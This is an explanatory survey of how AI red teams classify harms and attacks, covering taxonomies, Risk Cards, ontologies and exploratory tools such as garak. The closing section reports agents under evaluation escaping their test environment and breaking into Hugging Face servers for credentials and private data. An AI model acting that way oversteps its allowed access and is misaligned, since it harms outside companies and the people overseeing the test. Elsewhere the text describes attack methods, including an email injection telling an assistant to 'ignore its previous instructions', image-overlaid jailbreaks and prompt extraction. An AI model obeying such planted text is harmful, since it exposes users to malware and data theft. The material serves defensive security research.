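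The table shows where two harms would go. The entries for NIST's profile are inferred from its category names, as is the entry for false legal advice under Shelby and colleagues.

| Scheme | Size | False legal advice | A leaked home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 6 areas, 21 harms | Material harm from false or poor information | Leaking private information |
| Shelby and colleagues | 5 categories, 20 entries | Perhaps economic loss, if the user is fined | Privacy violations |
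| NIST's profile | 12 categories | Probably confabulation | Data privacy |
| AILuminate | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Specialized advice, if there is no disclaimer | Privacy |

False legal advice fits best in the scheme by Weidinger and colleagues, which gives medicine and law as examples. AILuminate also has a category for it, but its raters check only whether a response contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. A response that invents a court ruling but suggests seeing a lawyer therefore passes, while correct advice without a disclaimer fails. The rule is understandable because checking the law takes a lawyer, while almost anyone can spot a disclaimer. But a good grade for specialized advice is no evidence that the advice is sound. The AILuminate paper by Ghosh and colleagues lists inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark doesn't cover.

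All four schemes cover the leaked address under privacy, but the company contract that the stranger stole in the earlier email assistant example is harder to classify. AILuminate's privacy category covers personal information that could threaten someone's physical, digital or financial security, and a contract may contain none. The theft might count as an intellectual property violation, or it might not count at all. A security team would readily count it as a problem, because the contract was on its list of assets.

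Stereotyping is a more surprising gap, because it is a standard example of a responsible-AI harm and comes first in Weidinger and colleagues' list. AILuminate doesn't test for bias, so a model could currently earn a high grade while giving girls and boys quite different advice. MLCommons says that testing for bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions, while the benchmark judges single responses to single prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work on a test that uses pairs of prompts differing only in gender, for example about a girl and a boy who want to learn ballet, and compares how positive the replies are.

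Many categories in harm taxonomies, such as "toxic language" and "confabulation", describe kinds of output rather than injuries. Derczynski and colleagues use "hazard" for a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool, "harm" for what comes of it, such as a drowning, and "risk" for how likely and serious that harm is. By these definitions, AILuminate classifies hazards, and Ghosh and colleagues say they didn't develop its taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Many of the entries in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy do name harms, which are harder to test for because a rater who can spot a slur in a reply can't tell from that reply whether somebody lost a job opportunity.

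### What Risk Cards record

Derczynski and colleagues think broad taxonomies are valuable for surveying the field but too coarse for judging a single deployment. False statements are a serious risk when people ask a chatbot about politics and a small one when they use it to write fiction, yet a taxonomy has the same entry for both. Documentation written for a single model is too specific, because many models share the same risks and each developer would have to describe them again.

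Their alternative is the Risk Card, a short public document about one risk that any team can reuse. It names and describes the risk, places it in existing taxonomies, and gives evidence of the harm or a realistic scenario in which it occurs. It also records who could be harmed and how, what has to happen before the harm occurs, and example prompts and outputs.

The card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. The first two harms come from the text itself, but the publisher is at legal risk only if they publish the text without disavowing it. A taxonomy that classifies the output as "toxic language" doesn't capture this difference, which matters to a newspaper deciding whether to quote the output.

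Another card covers prompt extraction, in which someone gets a model to reveal its developer's confidential instructions. Harm occurs only if an outsider extracts the instructions, recognises that they are genuine and acts on them, so the card describes an attacker even though it is organised around a risk. The card also shows the limits of the taxonomies it refers to, because it classifies the problem as correctly inferring private information, although the model reveals its instructions rather than inferring them.

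A card for the legal chatbot might list the financial harm to the user and legal harm to the provider that could result if the user believes the advice and acts on it. A team testing a tool for novelists could reasonably leave that card out.

To assess a product, a team first writes down what it does, who will use it and which version they are testing. The team then selects the relevant cards and chooses people who can recognise each problem. Derczynski and colleagues suggest data protection specialists for leaks of commercial data, and members of a group for stereotypes about that group. The assessors probe the model by hand, using the examples on the card only as a starting point, and record how many attempts they made, which succeeded and which failed.

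The selection depends partly on the audience's own standards. Derczynski and colleagues mention an online investment forum whose members happily describe themselves in ableist terms, and minority groups who want to talk about themselves without a filter censoring them. Red teamers using a fixed category of offensive language could easily count both kinds of speech as failures.

This flexibility has drawbacks. Manual testing is expensive, and reading harmful text for hours is bad for assessors. The collection of cards also needs volunteers to keep it up to date. More seriously, whoever selects the cards decides what to test, so a company could leave out a card that would embarrass it. Derczynski and colleagues recognise the conflict of interest when a provider assesses its own model and want assessors to be as separate from the provider as possible. Because the cards are public, outsiders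 can at least ask why a company skipped one.

### Vague, overlapping and written by companies

Harm categories can be too vague to test. Derczynski and colleagues give "toxicity" as an example of a risk that researchers define too broadly. The usual remedy is a tighter definition with examples, which is the first of Ofcom's ten recommended practices. Ofcom cites the advocacy group Data & Society, which argues that red teaming is most useful when everyone would agree that the testers had found a flaw. AILuminate's disclaimer rule meets that standard, since two raters will rarely disagree about whether a disclaimer is there, but it replaces the question that matters to the user with an easier one. Some harms are hard to grade however carefully a team defines them.

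The categories also overlap. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of AILuminate, reports an effort to make them mutually exclusive. Ghosh and colleagues concede that a response can fall under more than one category. For example, a response that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crime. This overlap doesn't distort the overall score, because their raters decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category.

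Overlap between harm categories can distort the scores for individual hazards because AILuminate classifies each failure by its prompt. If a prompt about defamation produces a reply that defames nobody but helps the user commit fraud, the failure counts against defamation. A developer who trusted that score would try to fix the wrong thing. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a future version could classify the response instead. NIST's taxonomy of attacks also has overlap, with one technique listed under several of the attacker's goals.

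The third objection is that harm categories often just restate a company's content policy. Snap, which runs Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found in its image features. It gave them a list, initially about 100 descriptions of images to try to produce, based on what its terms of service and community guidelines prohibit. This made it easy to decide what deserved a reward, but a hacker who found a harmful image that Snap's rules didn't cover would have had little reason to report it. A security team that tests against a product specification likewise has little reason to report problems the specification doesn't cover.

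A company can take its categories from an outside source instead of writing its own. A service in the UK can start from the Online Safety Act, which specifies several kinds of content that are harmful to children. Others can use a public standard such as AILuminate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) does this on the grounds that nobody can compare or cite verdicts from a taxonomy a team made up itself. However, it merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven so that each has enough training examples, and it widens specialized advice to include other harmful guidance. Two teams that claim to follow AILuminate may therefore mean different things by the same category name.

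Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which develop language models themselves, helped write AILuminate, a public standard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote the guidelines in line with US cultural norms and held no public comment period. People also disagree about who should define the harms that such a standard covers. Companies that adopt the standard can leave out sexual content or specialized advice where they consider it irrelevant to their product. A company that does so should name the missing category beside its results, because a customer could otherwise assume that the chatbot was tested in that category and passed.

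## Ontologies that come before the tests

A list of harms or attacks is of limited use to other teams if each team works from its own list. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these lists differ. It describes the MIT repository's 1,725 risks, which were compiled from 74 frameworks and mostly sorted into 24 subdomains, such as toxic content and fraud. The frameworks covered only eight subdomains on average, with a range from one to 20. Just 7% of them included risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

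The frameworks also use the same words for different problems. "Privacy" may mean that a model shouldn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. Two red teams could both report testing for privacy and have no test in common.

Some researchers and standards bodies want to agree on an ontology before testing starts. They hope it would give teams a shared language, let them trace an impact back to the weakness behind it, and help them notice untested combinations of attacker, weakness and impact. It could also help teams translate between rival lists, and let software and regulators reuse the teams' records. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because an ontology that suits a regulator's database may not help a tester find failures.

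The MIT repository is good evidence that people lack a shared language, but it doesn't show that a common scheme would give them one. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks the same way. One of their two taxonomies sorts risks by cause, including whether a human or an AI system is responsible. False legal advice, for example, is hard to place because the model invents it but a person decides to act on it. About a fifth of the risks they sorted by cause went under "other" because the source was unclear or involved both humans and AI. The repository also doesn't record how risks interact, which an ontology is meant to do.

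### Microsoft's ontology

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes the ontology that Microsoft's AI red team uses. Its main parts are the actor, the weakness, the impact, the system under test (a model or application), and the testers' tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as scouting the target. A technique is a method, such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack.

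One attack can exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts. The ontology also includes mitigations, and one weakness may need several. The red team only identifies the risks, and product teams develop the mitigations. Where possible, the red team labels its tactics and techniques with entries from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS so that other security teams can recognise them.

The paper's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and the technique is a cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads, but clicking it might let an attacker steal the user's data or install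 malware.

A record in this form connects the trick to what the user could lose, but the ontology has no separate place for the person harmed. Here that person is the user, who only read a summary and who appears in the record only if the tester mentions them under the impact.

Impact comes last in Microsoft's diagram, but the paper advises red teams to start there and work backwards. For the email assistant, a team might start with malware on the user's computer, then ask what output could lead to it, such as a malicious link, and how that link could get into a summary. Working backwards also raises a question that examining the technique alone wouldn't, which is whether the assistant adds to the risk. The scammer could have put the link in the email in plain view, so the assistant makes matters worse mainly if users trust its summaries more than they trust strangers.

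The Microsoft team chooses the impacts by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A model's limits rule out some tests. For example, some attackers disguise malicious instructions by encoding them in base64, but a small model may not understand base64, so testing it with such instructions would probably waste time.

Microsoft's red team says that starting from impacts makes useful findings more likely. The team had conducted more than 80 operations by October 2024, so its judgement deserves some weight. But it doesn't compare operations that started from impacts with those that started from attack techniques.

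In their records, the link from impact to weakness can also be of little use to an engineer. In one case, the team tested a vision language model (VLM), which accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when testers laid the malicious instructions over an image. The record lists the weakness as "insufficient VLM safety training" and the impact as "generation of illegal content". An engineer would learn more from the procedure, which at least shows that the problem is with images.

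In three of its five case studies, the paper attributes the failure to insufficient or improper safety training. That may well be correct, but it adds little to saying that the model wasn't trained to avoid the behavior. The paper acknowledges limited insight into why a particular prompt produces harmful content. Identifying the underlying weakness is much more useful for ordinary software. In the paper's case study of a server flaw, the weakness was already in a public catalogue, and the product team could fix it by updating one component.

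### ETSI's move from a tree to a web

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a technical specification (TS 104 050) from the European standards organisation ETSI, argues that security standards already contain taxonomies that people take for granted. ETSI similarly wants to turn these into an explicit ontology, which it expects would make systems more resilient against attackers who use AI.

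ETSI starts with one of its own older taxonomies, a tree of threats in which forgery is a kind of manipulation and manipulation is a kind of threat. The only relation in the tree is "is a", so it can't easily show that one attack makes another possible. An attacker often has to intercept data before posing as an authorised user, and may have to pose as one before corrupting data. A red team that used the tree as a checklist could test each of these attacks separately and never try them in sequence.

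In ETSI's ontology, a threat agent enacts a threat, which consists of an asset, an agent and something harmful that the agent does to the asset. A vulnerability is a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. A weakness can therefore become a vulnerability without any change to the system, because attackers have learned to exploit it. A flaw that a red team finds but can't yet exploit may be only a weakness in ETSI's terms.

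ETSI's ontology covers AI both as a target, as when someone poisons a model's training data, and as part of an attack, as when criminals used voice-mimicking software to trick an energy company's employee into transferring $240,000. For the second case, ETSI defines an "AI threat agent" as a kind of threat agent that can observe, react and learn. It treats AI-enabled defences the same way. A team testing the email assistant could use this to distinguish a scammer who sends one fixed message from software that rewrites the message each time a filter blocks it.

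ETSI also asserts that AI changes how likely an attack is but not how much harm it does if it succeeds. This is a debatable claim for a shared framework. ETSI expects AI to let criminals attack many more targets, and an attack on a thousand companies at once could cause disruption that an attack on just one would not. A team that relied on this claim might not look for that wider disruption.

The specification contains definitions, diagrams and examples, but no trial in which a security team used the ontology. Its argument about the tree is convincing, since a list of types can't show a sequence of attacks, but it doesn't establish whether testers with the ontology would try more sequences.

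### One failure as a set of statements

ETSI recommends recording an ontology as three-part statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. This is the form used by the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard that lets software search the statements. The table applies this form to Microsoft's email example, extended so that the assistant also reads calendar invitations and a red team has run one test.

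| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Scammer | can write | Email |
| Scammer | can write | Calendar invitation |
| Assistant | reads | Email |
| Assistant | reads | Calendar invitation |
| Assistant | has weakness | Follows instructions in material it reads |
| Follows instructions in material it reads | can cause | Malicious link in a summary |
| Malicious link in a summary | can cause | Malware on the user's computer |
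| Test 1 | used | Email |
| Test 1 | produced | Malicious link in a summary |

Suppose the company wants to know which weakness could lead to malware on a user's computer. In words, the query is:

*Find every W such that the assistant has weakness W, and W can cause malware, directly or through other steps.*

The software follows the "can cause" relations back from the malware to the link, and from the link to the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. The company now knows to work on that tendency.

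The team can also look for gaps:

*Find every S such that the scammer can write S, the assistant reads S, and no test used S.*

Nobody has tested the combination of a scammer and a calendar invitation, although an invitation gives the scammer the same opportunity as an email. If a taxonomy listed "indirect prompt injection", the team would tick it off after the first test and could easily think it had finished.

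An ontology has an advantage over a spreadsheet when there are hundreds of rows from several teams. A spreadsheet would do for a small product, and anyone could answer both queries here by reading the nine rows. The answers also depend on what people recorded. If a tester tried an invitation but forgot to record it, the query will wrongly report a gap. It will also miss a real gap if nobody recorded that the assistant opens shared documents.

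There is some evidence that tracking coverage helps. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, argues that teams should report coverage alongside attack success rates, which don't show which classes of technique a red team never tried. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of an automated red-teaming system with parts of it removed. The results suggest that requiring the system to cover all six of its threat categories kept it from neglecting some of them. But a plain list of categories is enough for reporting or requiring coverage, and neither paper shows that testers gain anything from stating how the categories are related.

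### AIRO, VAIR and the regulator's questions

The most developed of these projects is the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which grew out of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage and document risks. Golpayegani and colleagues built AIRO so that companies could record this information in a form that software can read. They took most of the definitions from the Act and from international standards on AI and risk management.

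AIRO has 56 classes (its concepts) and 61 relations between them. One half describes how someone uses an AI system: the sector, the purpose, the user, and the "AI subject", meaning anyone affected by the system's use. The other half describes risk. The relation "hasRisk" joins the halves by connecting a risk to a system or one of its components.

A risk source is a threat or hazard that can give rise to a risk. A vulnerability is a property that makes a system susceptible to a risk source. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk that materialises, and it may have an impact on people, society or the environment. A risk control is a measure that detects, reduces or removes any of these.

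AIRO separates consequences from impacts because the international standards are mostly about an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess whether an abuser will attack the same victim again. In AIRO's terms, the consequence of bad data might be a risk score that is too low, and the impact is that a victim doesn't get police protection. Officers could raise the score, but according to an audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, they usually trusted it despite warning signs. A report that recorded only the inaccurate score would leave out the harm to the victim.

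A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies specific terms for AIRO's general classes. Its 402 classes include 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 risk sources, but only five kinds of impact. This imbalance suits VAIR's role, because a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk under the Act. But five kinds of impact are not many for a red team that wants to start from impacts, as Microsoft advises.

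Golpayegani and colleagues decided what to include by writing competency questions, which are questions that a finished ontology must be able to answer. They wrote four sets, on whether a system is high-risk, what its intended purpose is, how to document the system and its risks, and how to register it in the EU's database. They checked AIRO and VAIR against these questions. The test is sensible, but it shows only that the ontologies can answer a regulator's questions, and none of the four sets covers which attacks a team has left out.

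One of their examples is Proctify, a fictional system that watches students through a webcam during exams and warns an instructor about suspicious behaviour. Software decides whether such a system is high-risk based on its domain (education), purpose (detecting prohibited behaviour in tests), capability (facial recognition), user (the instructor) and subject (the student). The record also lists a risk of inaccuracy for people with darker skin, and bias testing as a control. Somebody had to know about that risk to record it, and the record doesn't show how often the system fails or whether the control works.

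The project leaves out the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, because the Act sets out a different risk-management process for them. AIRO has a class for such models, so a company could record that its product contains one. But the competency questions are about systems with an intended purpose, and a general chatbot may be used for homework, legal questions and emotional support. A red team testing such a chatbot would have trouble filling in the purpose field, even though the answer determines which harms matter most.

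### What software can do with the statements

Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cite AIRO and found that 22 reused it, while most of the others mentioned it as related work or background. Of 58 works that cite VAIR, eight reused it. A community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has added concepts from both ontologies to its vocabulary for data and AI. This is evidence that people find the ontologies useful for building other things, though it comes from the ontologies' creators.

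*Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, 2026) extends AIRO so that software can do work that experts at Siemens had been doing by hand. A project team answers 33 yes-or-no questions about its system, and a program called a reasoner applies 63 rules to link the project to its relevant hazards. One rule makes hallucination a relevant hazard for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video.

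The researchers used 50 of these rules to assess two projects. The rules flagged 42 hazards for a fictional human-resources chatbot, which the researchers had designed to trigger as many as possible, and 11 for a real voice assistant. On 15 representative rules, the results matched the experts' assessment exactly, and the reasoner took less than a second per project.

Two projects are too few to establish how reliable the method is. The example still supports the claim about traceability rather well, because anyone can follow a flagged hazard back to the rule and the answer that triggered it. But this trace only explains why the software flagged the hazard, and nobody has yet attacked the chatbot to see whether the hazard is real. The software also can't flag a hazard that nobody has written a rule for.

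Test results can go into an ontology too. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) combines an ontology with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. Such a case resembles the safety cases that Google DeepMind's researchers ask red teams to attack. A company might claim that a filter protects its chatbot against prompts with unusual mixtures of characters. The ontology would link that claim to the attacks it concerns and to their measured success rates. If a red team later recorded a higher rate, engineers could look up which claims depended on the old figure.

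That would be useful, because a company can easily keep citing a defence after someone has broken it. But Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues present their work as research in progress and illustrate it with toy examples. They haven't tried it on a deployed system, and people still have to write the arguments and the ontology by hand.

### Translating between rival lists

IBM's researchers accept that companies will keep using different lists of risks, and try to connect them. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which groups risks by where they arise, such as in a model's input or output. It also introduces Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools built on an ontology that links IBM's taxonomy to others. A company that has sorted its tests by one list can then look up the related entries in another without sorting the tests again.

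The mapping is helpful, but the risks it links are not always equivalent. The Atlas's entry for hallucination lists two related risks, "confabulation" from NIST and "overreliance" from OWASP's top ten. Confabulation is nearly the same thing under another name. Overreliance is a different problem, in which people trust a system too much, and it makes hallucinations more harmful. A red team that treated the three as equivalent might test whether a chatbot invents court rulings and then claim to have tested whether users check them.

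*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, which has nine taxonomies. Its ontology borrows from AIRO, including AIRO's definition of risk. A user describes what an AI system is for and chooses a taxonomy. A language model then picks out the risks that seem relevant, and the user reviews them.

Their example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. For this chatbot, the system suggests risks such as data privacy and confabulation. A user who selects confabulation sees its definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible controls and benchmarks that might measure it. This could save a team hours of reading. But "confabulation" is only the name of a risk, so the team would still have to work out how the chatbot might fail a particular patient, perhaps by telling someone with chest pain to wait until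 morning.

The user's choice of taxonomy also limits the result, since the model selects risks only from that taxonomy and each one covers different risks. If the taxonomy has no entry for overreliance, the list could look reasonable but omit that risk. The user might find it by following links to other taxonomies, but only if somebody had made the relevant link.

As evidence, Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to an online demonstration, positive informal feedback and interest from customers. This evidence shows that people want help with the confusing array of lists, but not how often the language model misses a relevant risk or whether two experts would agree on the links between taxonomies. Those would be fairly easy to measure, and they matter more than the number of visitors.

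### Does an ontology help a red team find more?

No published study appears to show that a red team found more problems because it had an ontology. The nearest result is in *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system for AI agents. Without its graph of how the target agent interacts with its surroundings, the system found no vulnerabilities. But that graph mapped the target, while a risk ontology describes kinds of actor, weakness and impact. The result suggests that knowing how a target's parts connect can matter a great deal to an automated attacker, but it is little evidence of whether a diagram of risk concepts helps human testers.

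A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Two groups of similar testers could attack the same product for the same number of hours, one with an ontology and the other with a plain list of the same categories. People who didn't know which group had found each weakness could then count the distinct ones. If the second group had no list, the experiment could show only that some preparation is better than none.

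Until someone does this, there is a stronger case for using ontologies to record and compare findings than to make them. Consistent records are still useful, because a company with a hundred products needs to know whether a weakness in one also exists in the others, and it can't find out if every team describes the weakness differently.

### Rigidity, upkeep and false completeness

An ontology can force a failure into a form that doesn't suit it. Microsoft's red team concedes that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive" and encourages other red teams to treat its ontology as modular. ETSI's specification, for example, lists users' overconfidence in a model as a potential threat, such as when someone assumes an AI-based antivirus program will catch kinds of malware that weren't in its training data. Yet its definition of a threat requires an agent who does something harmful to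 an asset, and nobody is attacking the overconfident user. A tester who followed the definition strictly would have to leave this problem out or invent an attacker.

AIRO works better here because both hazards and threats can be risk sources. Its designers also deliberately left some relations loose. For example, "hasRisk" doesn't specify what sort of thing may have a risk. An automated checking tool flagged this kind of looseness as a pitfall, but the designers kept it for flexibility. As a result, software has less information for catching nonsensical statements. With modular use, teams can also lose the shared language that was a main reason for adopting an ontology, for example if one drops the actor and another redefines impact.

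Somebody also has to keep the ontology up to date. Golpayegani and colleagues revised theirs through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, and the EU amended the Act again in July 2026. The researchers found that the general concepts hardly changed while the specific ones kept growing, so they moved the specific ones into VAIR. A red team could likewise keep "actor", "weakness" and "impact" fixed and let the entries under them change. Someone would still have to add and check entries, and a team two weeks from a product launch will probably put that off.

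Language models can do some of that work with supervision. At Siemens, a model translated the hazard rules into the formal language that the reasoner uses. It produced a first prototype in hours rather than weeks, but every rule needed at least one correction. Goyal and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes into five types, four of which a reader couldn't detect by reading the rules. In one version, the rules mistakenly classified the chatbot as a kind of hazard.

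Another of these mistakes shows how an ontology can make testing look complete when it isn't. The model recorded a system's output under the general heading "modality" instead of as text or audio. The rules covered only text and audio, so they flagged nothing. The reasoner had worked correctly, but anyone reading the result would have concluded that the hazards didn't apply. A missing row in a spreadsheet can mislead readers in the same way, but they may be less likely to question a formal system that has just passed a consistency check.

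A carefully maintained ontology will still have gaps. ETSI says that most ontologies are incomplete because each covers a particular domain while real things belong to several. Its example is the potato, which belongs in an ontology of plants and also in one of foods. Knowing that a potato is related to a tomato won't tell anyone that poutine exists. ETSI also illustrates the point with an equation:

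Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + μ

Y is the domain that the ontology is supposed to explain, each X is a concept, each β is that concept's relation to the domain, and μ stands for the concepts nobody has thought of. The equation is only an illustration, since ETSI gives no way to measure these quantities. μ is the important term for a red team because the query for untested combinations can find a missing pair of known things, such as a scammer and a calendar invitation, but can't return a kind of harm that isn't in the ontology.

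*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* makes much the same point about benchmarks, which measure harms that people have already defined. When a model gains a new ability, such as being unusually persuasive, Microsoft's red team explores what someone could do with it and helps define new categories of harm. The team's ontology gives it a structure for recording what it finds, but testers have to notice a harm before they can record its impact.

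## Exploring first and naming the problem afterwards

Some red teamers think a team should start testing before it settles what counts as a problem. They argue that new systems fail in ways nobody has listed, so a team working from a list will mostly confirm what it already suspected. They want testers to use the system, notice what goes wrong and build the categories from what they find.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that red teaming adds little when a developer can already recognise a failure automatically, because the developer can filter that failure out of the model's training data or its replies. They consider red teaming most valuable when nobody can yet say exactly what the failure looks like. They compare this to searching for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". Their argument slightly understates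 the value of red teaming for known failures, because a developer with a filter still needs someone to check whether attackers can get around it.

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak* that the vulnerabilities of language models are an open class, so nobody can know all of them even for a single model. They also point to the older purpose of red teams, which was to challenge the assumptions of the people in charge, and a checklist written by those people is poorly suited to that.

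### How early red teamers worked

Much of the evidence on how people explore comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each for more names. The participants included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't, and four agreed to talk.

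The study is itself an example of exploring first. It uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers draw their categories from the interviews instead of choosing them beforehand. Inie and her co-authors didn't call the activity red teaming when they began, and only four participants used that term. Others called it prompt engineering, hacking or alchemy. After tagging more than 2,000 passages, the researchers settled on "red teaming" because the participants all looked for a model's limits, meant no harm, wrote their prompts by hand, borrowed from each other and accepted that they often didn't know why a prompt worked.

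Most participants red-teamed models out of curiosity or for fun, though many also worried about harm. One described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then losing an hour or two to trial and error. Some made a game of it, for example by trying to get a drug recipe. Others wanted something to post online, or were looking for security holes, bias, toxic language or false statements. The professionals judged an attack by whether it exposed a failure, while hobbyists often just wanted the model to obey.

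One professional's account supports the exploratory view. This person's team started with an academic framework for attacking machine learning systems. The next systems it tested produced text instead of a number, so it needed new tools. It went back to "square one" and did what people on Twitter were doing. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show which failures the framework would have missed.

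The researchers also drew two distinctions from the interviews that they hadn't seen in earlier taxonomies of harm: whether the user is trying to get harmful content, and whether the output affects the user or somebody else. A rude reply hardly matters if someone spent 20 messages provoking the chatbot in private, but it matters more if a prankster can make a bot insult strangers on social media. A model that reveals sensitive information is a serious risk even if it takes the user 20 messages to get it. The category "toxic language" doesn't include these distinctions. Inie and colleagues didn't ask directly about harms, so they don't claim to have found all of them, and they call the study a snapshot of its time. Many of the attacks they recorded no longer work on the most popular models.

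### When the definition arrives

Casper and colleagues make deciding which outputs are bad a separate stage of red teaming. In their Explore stage, the team collects a large sample of the target model's outputs, groups similar ones together and draws some from each group to show the range of what the model does. In Establish, people read these outputs, choose a set of labels, one of which marks the unwanted behaviour, and label the examples. The team then trains a classifier to imitate their judgements. In Exploit, the team trains another model to write prompts, rewarding it when the classifier flags the target model's reply and when the prompts differ from one another. In one test without the reward for variety, the prompt-writing model produced the same prompt 61 times out of 100.

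In their main experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3 that is long out of date. They asked people to label statements as true or false by common knowledge. They had found many opinions, vague claims and obscure facts in the Explore stage, so they added a third label, "neither". They ended up with 20,000 statements, 18% of them labeled "neither".

For comparison, they trained a classifier on an existing dataset of only true and false claims. With this classifier, the prompt writer learned to elicit violent or nonsensical text. The classifier labeled 95% of that text false, although most of it made no claim that could be true or false. With the new classifier, the prompt writer instead elicited garbled statements about US politics. The new classifier labeled 74% of these false, compared with 30% of the original sample.

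This is better evidence that a ready-made definition can go wrong than that the new one worked. The 74% comes from the classifier that the prompt writer had learned to satisfy, and that classifier had recognised only 44% of the false statements in a separate check. The extra label can't fully explain the difference, because when ChatGPT labelled the same statements with the same three labels, the resulting classifier was also easy to fool.

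The definition also missed popular misconceptions. The labellers went by what a typical person would believe, so they marked as true a statement that camels store water in their humps. A red team using these labels would overlook a model that repeats such misconceptions, even though these could mislead more people than obvious falsehoods.

Casper and colleagues also knew from the start that they were looking for falsehoods, and exploring helped them refine that category. They leave for future work the case where a team has no idea what failure looks like. Their other experiment, on toxic text from the even older GPT-2, used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human judges.

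garak, an open-source tool, leaves more of the decision until after the test. It sends a model up to thousands of prompts and scans the replies for signs of failure. Derczynski and colleagues argue that the same output can be a weakness in one setting and not in another. Suppose a model invents the name of a software package. In a short story this is harmless, but if a coding assistant does it, an attacker could publish malware under that name and wait for programmers to install it. The organisation deploying the model therefore needs a policy on what it may do, and the results of a scan can help it write one.

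They even say that a model with no policy has no failure mode, and that getting hostile content out of it "may be bad form" but isn't a security issue. This makes sense for restrictions, since nobody can break a rule that doesn't exist, but it works badly for harm to people. A user who acts on false legal advice can be fined whether or not the chatbot's owner had a policy.

In practice, garak also contains many definitions of failure. Each probe looks for one kind of vulnerability, and the detectors search for particular phrases or use classifiers trained to spot traits such as toxicity. Derczynski and colleagues admit that a phrase detector finds only issues that somebody already knew about. The tool does include an automated attacker that adapts to a model's replies, but the version in the paper was designed to elicit toxic text, so somebody had chosen its target too. It got toxic replies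 17% of the time from GPT-2 and 2.9% from GPT-4, figures now only of historical interest. A team using garak can decide afterwards which results matter, but it will see only results that the detectors can recognise.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* uses an automated scam to illustrate its point that benchmarks miss harms nobody has defined yet. Microsoft's red team got one of the most capable models of the time to accept the goal of defrauding someone and gave it information about persuasion techniques. The team then connected the model to software that recognises and produces speech, so it could talk to a victim. A benchmark that scores written replies one at a time wouldn't have tested this combination.

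The system was a proof of concept, and Microsoft reports no figures on whether it would fool real people. The MIT repository's taxonomy already includes fraud, so the red team had found a new way to commit a known harm, without a human scammer on the line. That is still worth knowing, but it is a smaller claim than finding a new kind of harm.

Microsoft's work on users in distress comes closer to deriving a definition from testing. Its testers talked to chatbots while posing as people who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves. The red team was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, which would describe realistic scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

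Microsoft's red team doesn't want to replace benchmarks, which make it easy to compare several models on the same data. It suggests that red teams' findings can go into new benchmarks.

### When the systems under test attacked outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If new systems fail in ways that no existing list includes, this incident should be a good example.

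OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. For 198 of its 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

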